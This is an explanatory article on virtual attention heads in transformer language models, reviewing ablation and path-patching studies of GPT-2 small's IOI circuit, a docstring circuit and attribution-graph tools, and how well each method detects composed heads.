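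Effectiveness was a better guide to importance. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), from about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while harmful ones were common in the middle of the range.

A one-layer model has no virtual attention heads, so this study doesn't test them directly. But a virtual head's OV matrix is also a product of weights that passes through a crowded residual stream, and the same kind of interference could inflate it. A composition score doesn't depend on the model's input text or on where its heads attend. Finding out whether a virtual head matters requires measuring its effect on the model's predictions.

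### Removing virtual heads from a running model

Another reason Elhage and colleagues ran such a test was that virtual heads might matter together even if each one was negligible. A virtual head has no separate output to set to zero, since its contribution is mixed into the output of the later head. The researchers therefore ran the model several times on the same text, using outputs saved from one run in the next.

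The method is easiest to follow in a two-layer model. Let $x^0$ be the embedded text, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the combined effects of all heads in the first and second layers, respectively, with their attention patterns held fixed.

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The model now predicts from $x^0$ alone, and the saved outputs are $F_1x^0$ and $F_2x^0$.
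3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the new ones. The final stream is $x^0 + F_1x^0 + F_2x^0$, which includes every individual head but no virtual heads. The second layer now reads the first layer's output, so its newly computed output is $F_2x^0 + F_2F_1x^0$. Save this for the next run.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The final stream is $x^0 + F_1x^0 + F_2x^0 + F_2F_1x^0$, the same as in the normal model.

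The last two runs differ only by $F_2F_1x^0$, the sum of all the virtual heads, so the drop in loss from step 3 to step 4 is their joint contribution. In a deeper model, each further run adds virtual heads made of one more attention head than those added by the run before.

Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had a "pretty small marginal effect". They concluded that efforts to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer. The bug in the composition scores affected only the one diagram, so this result still stands. It is also the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, because it comes from measuring the combined contribution of all the virtual heads on real text.

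The result is not evidence against Q- or K-composition, because the recorded attention patterns already include their effects. An induction head therefore keeps working in step 3 even though it depends on an earlier head. Virtual heads could also have a large effect on a few tokens despite a small average effect. If they improved the prediction of one token in a thousand by a full nat, the average loss would fall by only 0.001 nats.

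Elhage and colleagues wrote that virtual heads might well be more important in other models, especially larger ones.

### A small model that depends on V-composition

Virtual heads can matter a great deal even in a two-layer model. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained tiny models on a version of the IOI task without ordinary language. Each sequence contains a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the model must give the name that appeared only once. For example, the answer after "Anna Tom Tom" is "Anna". Six names make 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so there are 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all of them.

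One of the models had two layers with one head each, and no MLP layers or layer normalization. The first head moved information about the opening names to the position of the repeated name. The second head could then move that information from there to the marker, which is how a virtual head moves information.

Adhikari found that subtracting the first head's output from only the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from only the values cut accuracy by about 93%, and from only the keys by about 27%. With 60 sequences, a 93% drop means the model got 56 more of them wrong. Adhikari writes in the abstract that the model composes information "primarily through query-key interactions", but the value route mattered almost as much as the query route and far more than the key route. In discussing the experiment, Adhikari names Q- and V-composition as the two that the model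 relies on.

The value test is closely comparable to the 2021 one. Changing only the second head's value input leaves its attention pattern unchanged, and the first head's output still reaches the logits directly, so the test removes only the virtual head, as in step 3 above. Removing the virtual head ruined this model's performance, though it had made little difference to a model trained on ordinary text.

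However, the drop reflects more than lost information. A model that guessed between the two names in the sequence would be right half the time, but this one was almost always wrong without the virtual head, so the subtraction must also have pushed it towards wrong answers. The second head had learned to work with the first head's output, and its remaining values may make little sense without that output.

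The model's dimensions also made composition hard to avoid. Each head could read and write all 8 dimensions of the residual stream, whereas a head in GPT-2 small can use only 64 of 768. The chance level for a composition score in an 8-dimensional stream is about 0.35, roughly ten times higher than in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues' argument that heads can easily avoid interacting doesn't apply to such a narrow model.

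The task doesn't require a virtual head either. Adhikari found that a single layer with two heads solved it perfectly, with half as many attention weights and no composition. One head added together information about both opening names, and the other contrasted the correct name with the incorrect one, so that the incorrect name roughly cancelled out. A single layer with one head failed, giving each name a probability of about 0.5. Adhikari suggests that the two-layer model learned to compose because composition is easier to learn than keeping the two heads in separate parts of the stream, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

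## Do larger language models use virtual heads, and how do later tools treat them?

GPT-2 small uses virtual attention heads in at least one task, indirect object identification. To complete "After Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna", the model moves information about the first "Tom" to the second "Tom", and from there to the final "to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered this route while working out how the model does the task (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

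### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the other one in 99.3% of these sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this margin, which they call the logit difference, to 26 heads. The main route has four steps:

1. At the second "Tom", two Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "Tom", and two induction heads attend to the word after it, "got". Both pairs write information about where the first "Tom" is.
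2. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "Tom" and copy this information to "to". ("S" stands for the subject, Tom.)
3. The copied information changes the queries of three Name Mover heads, so they attend less to "Tom" and more to "Anna".
4. The Name Mover heads copy "Anna" to the output.

The virtual heads come from the first two steps. The S-Inhibition heads write information about the position of the first "Tom" without attending to it, so Wang and colleagues inferred that they get this information from other heads through "value composition". Four earlier heads and four later ones can pair to form up to 16 virtual heads. The circuit also contains the other two kinds of composition. The third step is Q-composition, and the induction heads find "got" through K-composition with previous-token heads.

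To find out what the chain carries, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the Duplicate Token and induction heads with their output on altered sentences. They compared the resulting drop in logit difference with the drop from replacing the S-Inhibition heads' own output. The drop was at least 88% as large when the alteration changed the position information, but less than 8% as large when it changed the repeated name and kept its position. The virtual heads therefore carry a pointer to the first "Tom", not the name itself. The pointer probably encodes the distance between the two mentions, because lengthening the sentence's opening made no difference.

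Carrying a pointer is the kind of small task that Elhage and colleagues envisioned for virtual heads. It also fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that two parts of a duplicate-detecting head's OV matrix dominate its V-composition.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues tested each link in the circuit with a method they call path patching. It measures how much one head affects the answer through a particular input of a later head. For the link between a Duplicate Token head and the values of the S-Inhibition heads, it works like this:

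1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "After Eve and Sam got home, Paul handed the keys to". Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head's output at its saved value, except that the Duplicate Token head gets its output from the other sentence. Recompute the MLP layers as usual, and record the values that the S-Inhibition heads would now compute.
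3. Run the original sentence once more and replace only those values. Let all later layers respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference drops, the answer depends on this link. Holding the other heads fixed in the second run rules out routes through a third head. The same procedure works for queries and keys. Wang and colleagues found that the values of the S-Inhibition heads mattered most, and that replacing their queries had no significant effect. Some earlier heads affected the answer through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, including three that had no significant effect through the values.

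Path patching doesn't fully isolate a virtual head. In the second run, the MLP layers respond to the changed head, so part of the measured effect may pass through them, and the product of two OV matrices doesn't describe that part. Wang and colleagues also write that they didn't have time to check whether the OV matrices of the Duplicate Token heads copy position information. Merullo and colleagues later filled part of this gap by finding the V-composition in the weights.

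The circuit is incomplete. Its 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 logits. This is less of a problem for the virtual heads, because path patching measured the link between their component heads in the full model.

### A second check, from 2026

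Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the same links with a method that needs only one sentence. Their algorithm, UNPACK, runs the model once and fixes its attention patterns and MLP activations at the values from that run. It then works backwards from the answer, dividing credit among the components that contributed. At each head, it splits the credit equally among the queries, keys and values, and divides each share among the earlier components that supplied that input.

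For the virtual heads, Chen and colleagues started from the S-Inhibition heads instead of the answer and ranked earlier heads by the credit they received through the values. With 100 prompts and four S-Inhibition heads, this gave 400 rankings. The table shows the median rank of the best-placed head of each type and how often any head of that type appeared.

| Earlier heads | Without layer-0 heads | With layer-0 heads |
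|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 1 (95%) | 1 (100%) |
| Induction | 2 (96%) | 5 (96%) |
| Previous Token | 10 (21%) | 17 (21%) |

The two types that Wang and colleagues had named ranked highest. Chen and colleagues left the heads of layer 0, the first layer, out of their main ranking because those heads get a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. But one of the two Duplicate Token heads that Wang and colleagues identified is in layer 0, so the main ranking includes only the other one.

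UNPACK measures contribution, not causal effect, and a head can supply much of a later head's input without affecting the answer. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with ones in which no name repeats. The Duplicate Token head in layer 3 supplied 4.39% of the S-Inhibition heads' credit on the original prompts but only 0.21% when no name repeated. For one of the induction heads, the share fell from 3.01% to 0.25%. These figures combine queries, keys and values, so they show that the heads respond to the task but not that they do so only through V-composition.

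Evidence from larger models is less direct. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the second mention of the repeated name always got less credit for predicting that name than the first mention did. This suggests these models also suppress the repeated name. But this measure of credit adds up every route through the model, so virtual heads may or may not be responsible.

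Heads can also read their values from MLP layers, in which case there is no virtual head. One example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a year later than 1732. Earlier researchers had concluded that seven heads in this circuit read their values from MLP layers 1–3. After excluding layer 0, Chen and colleagues found at least one of those layers among the top three sources for six of the seven heads.

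### What a test with frozen attention would miss

The virtual heads in the IOI circuit mainly affect the answer by changing where the Name Mover heads attend, so they don't need to raise the score of "Anna" directly.

A test that freezes all attention patterns would therefore miss the virtual heads' main effect. If someone repeated the 2021 ablation on GPT-2 small with the sentence about Anna and Tom, the Name Mover heads would keep their attention patterns from the normal run, which the virtual heads had already influenced. They would still attend to "Anna" and copy it after the ablation removed the virtual heads. Path patching detects the effect because later attention patterns can change in its last run.

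The 2021 result still stands, but the small effect that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model is weak evidence about how much virtual heads matter in deeper models. With only two layers, no head came after a virtual head, so a virtual head could affect only the logits. In a model with at least three layers, a virtual head can also affect a later head.

### The docstring circuit

In 2023, researchers described a circuit that contains another virtual head with this role. The circuit is in a four-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text and Python code. The model can predict argument names in a docstring, the description programmers write inside a function. If a function has the arguments "load, size, files, last", and its docstring has already described "load" and "size", the model should continue with "files".

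The researchers added extra argument names so that the model couldn't succeed just by counting lines. It then had to find "size" in the list of arguments and take the next name. To prepare for this step, a layer-1 head copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and a layer-2 head copies that information from the comma to "files". This V-composition produces a virtual head that reaches two tokens back, much like the one in "old red barn".

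The position of "files" now carries the information that "size" came before it. At the end of the docstring, the same layer-1 head acts as an induction head and copies information about "size" from the previous line. Two layer-3 heads then match the information at the two positions, attend to "files" and copy it to the output. The virtual head contributes to the keys of these layer-3 heads, whereas the virtual heads in the IOI circuit contribute to queries. Freezing the attention patterns would hide its effect here too.

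The evidence for this circuit is weaker. The researchers replaced whole head outputs and inferred the kinds of composition from how the heads behaved, without testing queries, keys and values separately. They estimated that the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. Eight heads gave the correct answer 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. The full model's accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers removed two other heads, so some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

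### Do long chains fade out?

GPT-2 small has trillions of paths through its heads, and larger models have far more. One argument suggests that many of these virtual heads are negligible because later layers can barely read the output of much earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer. After layer normalization, an early head's output therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. After 30 layers, the vector is about $1.045^{30} \approx 3.7$ times as long, so the head's output counts for roughly a quarter as much as it did at first.

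The researcher who proposed this argument called it naive speculation. A plausible reply is that a model could amplify the few pieces of information it needs much later. For example, a head in a middle layer could read mainly what an early head wrote and write it back at the larger scale of its own layer. The argument is therefore strongest against virtual heads whose members are far apart, and weaker against chains in which each head is close to the next.

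An experiment on GPT-2 XL gives the argument limited support. Each layer could read only what a set number of preceding layers had written. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest window and approached the normal value of 3.14 as the window grew. Information from much earlier layers mattered less, but the loss fell fastest between windows of 10 and 25 layers, so the model relies on a good deal of information from more than 10 layers back.

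The result is also hard to interpret. Layers near the start of the model have few layers before them, so a longer window soon covers all of those and leaves the early layers unrestricted. Part of the improvement therefore comes from restricting fewer layers. The restriction also removed the output of both MLP layers and heads outside the window, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of virtual heads.

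### Attribution graphs add the chains together

Since 2025, Anthropic's researchers have studied larger models with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features that stand in for the model's MLP layers, and its edges show how strongly one feature directly affects another. Ameisen and colleagues made these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

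The calculation of an edge is a form of path expansion. With the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalization frozen, Ameisen and colleagues add up every route between two features through attention heads and skip connections. A route from position $j$ to position $i$ that passes through head $h_1$, an intermediate position $k$ and head $h_2$ contributes

$$A^{h_2}_{ik}\, A^{h_1}_{kj}\; W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$$

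apart from the frozen scaling factors. Adding this up over all intermediate positions gives exactly what the virtual head $h_2 \circ h_1$ moves from $j$ to $i$. An edge can therefore include many virtual heads of different lengths, along with single heads and, if the two features are at the same position, the direct path. But it gives only the total, so a reader of the graph can't tell how much of an edge comes from virtual heads. Ameisen and colleagues call this total, before multiplying by the first feature's activation, a "virtual weight".

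They also tried to describe connections between features without reference to any particular prompt. Their basic version leaves out attention. They suggest adding a separate weight for each attention head, but note that this would still miss interactions that pass through "compositions of heads".

Attribution graphs have the same limitation as the frozen ablation. They include information that virtual heads move, but not how it affects where later heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reached the prediction, but not why the model attended to "Sally". On an IOI sentence, such a graph would likewise connect "Anna" to the answer but omit the main effect of the virtual heads that steered the model away from "Tom".

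### Attention features combine heads in parallel

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied another way for heads to work together. They looked for "attention features", single behaviors that a model may spread over several heads. Their multi-token transcoders learn features that each use a weighted mixture of the attention patterns in one layer. Restricting each feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

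An attention feature of this kind adds the patterns of heads that work in parallel, as in $\alpha A^{h_1} + \beta A^{h_2}$. It is therefore not a virtual head, which multiplies the patterns of heads that work in sequence. The transcoders cover one layer at a time, so they can't represent a chain of heads across layers.

Jermyn and colleagues also compared the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. At the same error, one set of features shared by both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate sets. They took this as evidence that attention features extend across layers. V-composition could produce a similar result, since a layer-10 head that reads what a layer-4 head wrote would have related value vectors. Two heads that independently read the same information from the residual stream could also produce it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish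 these cases.

The researchers presented these results as preliminary, and a confirmed case has been hard to find. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspected that some attention features are spread over several heads, but they reported no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Later tools split chains into steps

Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge in an attribution graph. Splitting the existing edges by head was impractical because the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 12 heads per layer, features five layers apart have $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible sequences of heads and skips, before counting the intermediate positions.

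They avoided the problem by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then contain more than one head in sequence, so they could calculate each head's contribution to an edge, which they call its head loading. A virtual head appears in these graphs as two or more edges, and the features between them show what information the chain carries at each stage. The graph doesn't combine these steps into one head with its own pattern and OV matrix. Another drawback is that effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

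The same work introduced QK attributions, which explain an attention score as a sum of interactions between features at the two positions. The earlier graphs did not explain attention scores. In principle, a researcher could follow a chain of heads to the last position, then use QK attributions to see how the information the chain delivered changed a later head's attention.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may contain a chain of this kind. Kamath and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. An earlier hypothesis was that one head copies "B" to "1945", another copies it from there to the end of the prompt, and later heads use that copy to attend to the original "B". The first two steps would form a virtual head, and the third would give it the same role as the virtual heads in the IOI circuit. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to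 the correct option and could change the model's answer by altering the features that mark an option as correct. Those interventions tested how the model chooses an option, so they don't show whether it copies "B" twice.

HeadVis, an interactive tool from 2026, focuses on single heads, showing where a head attends across many texts and which features it reads and writes. Users of Anthropic's internal version can also pick two positions and rank all heads by how strongly they attend from one to the other, so they can trace a chain by hand, one step at a time.

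Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. They found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

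They correctly describe this as K-composition. The pair would also form a virtual head if the later head's OV matrix passed on the information about Zambia, but they don't report testing this. They don't use the term "virtual attention head", and neither do Kamath and colleagues or Jermyn and colleagues, even where their tools could reveal one.
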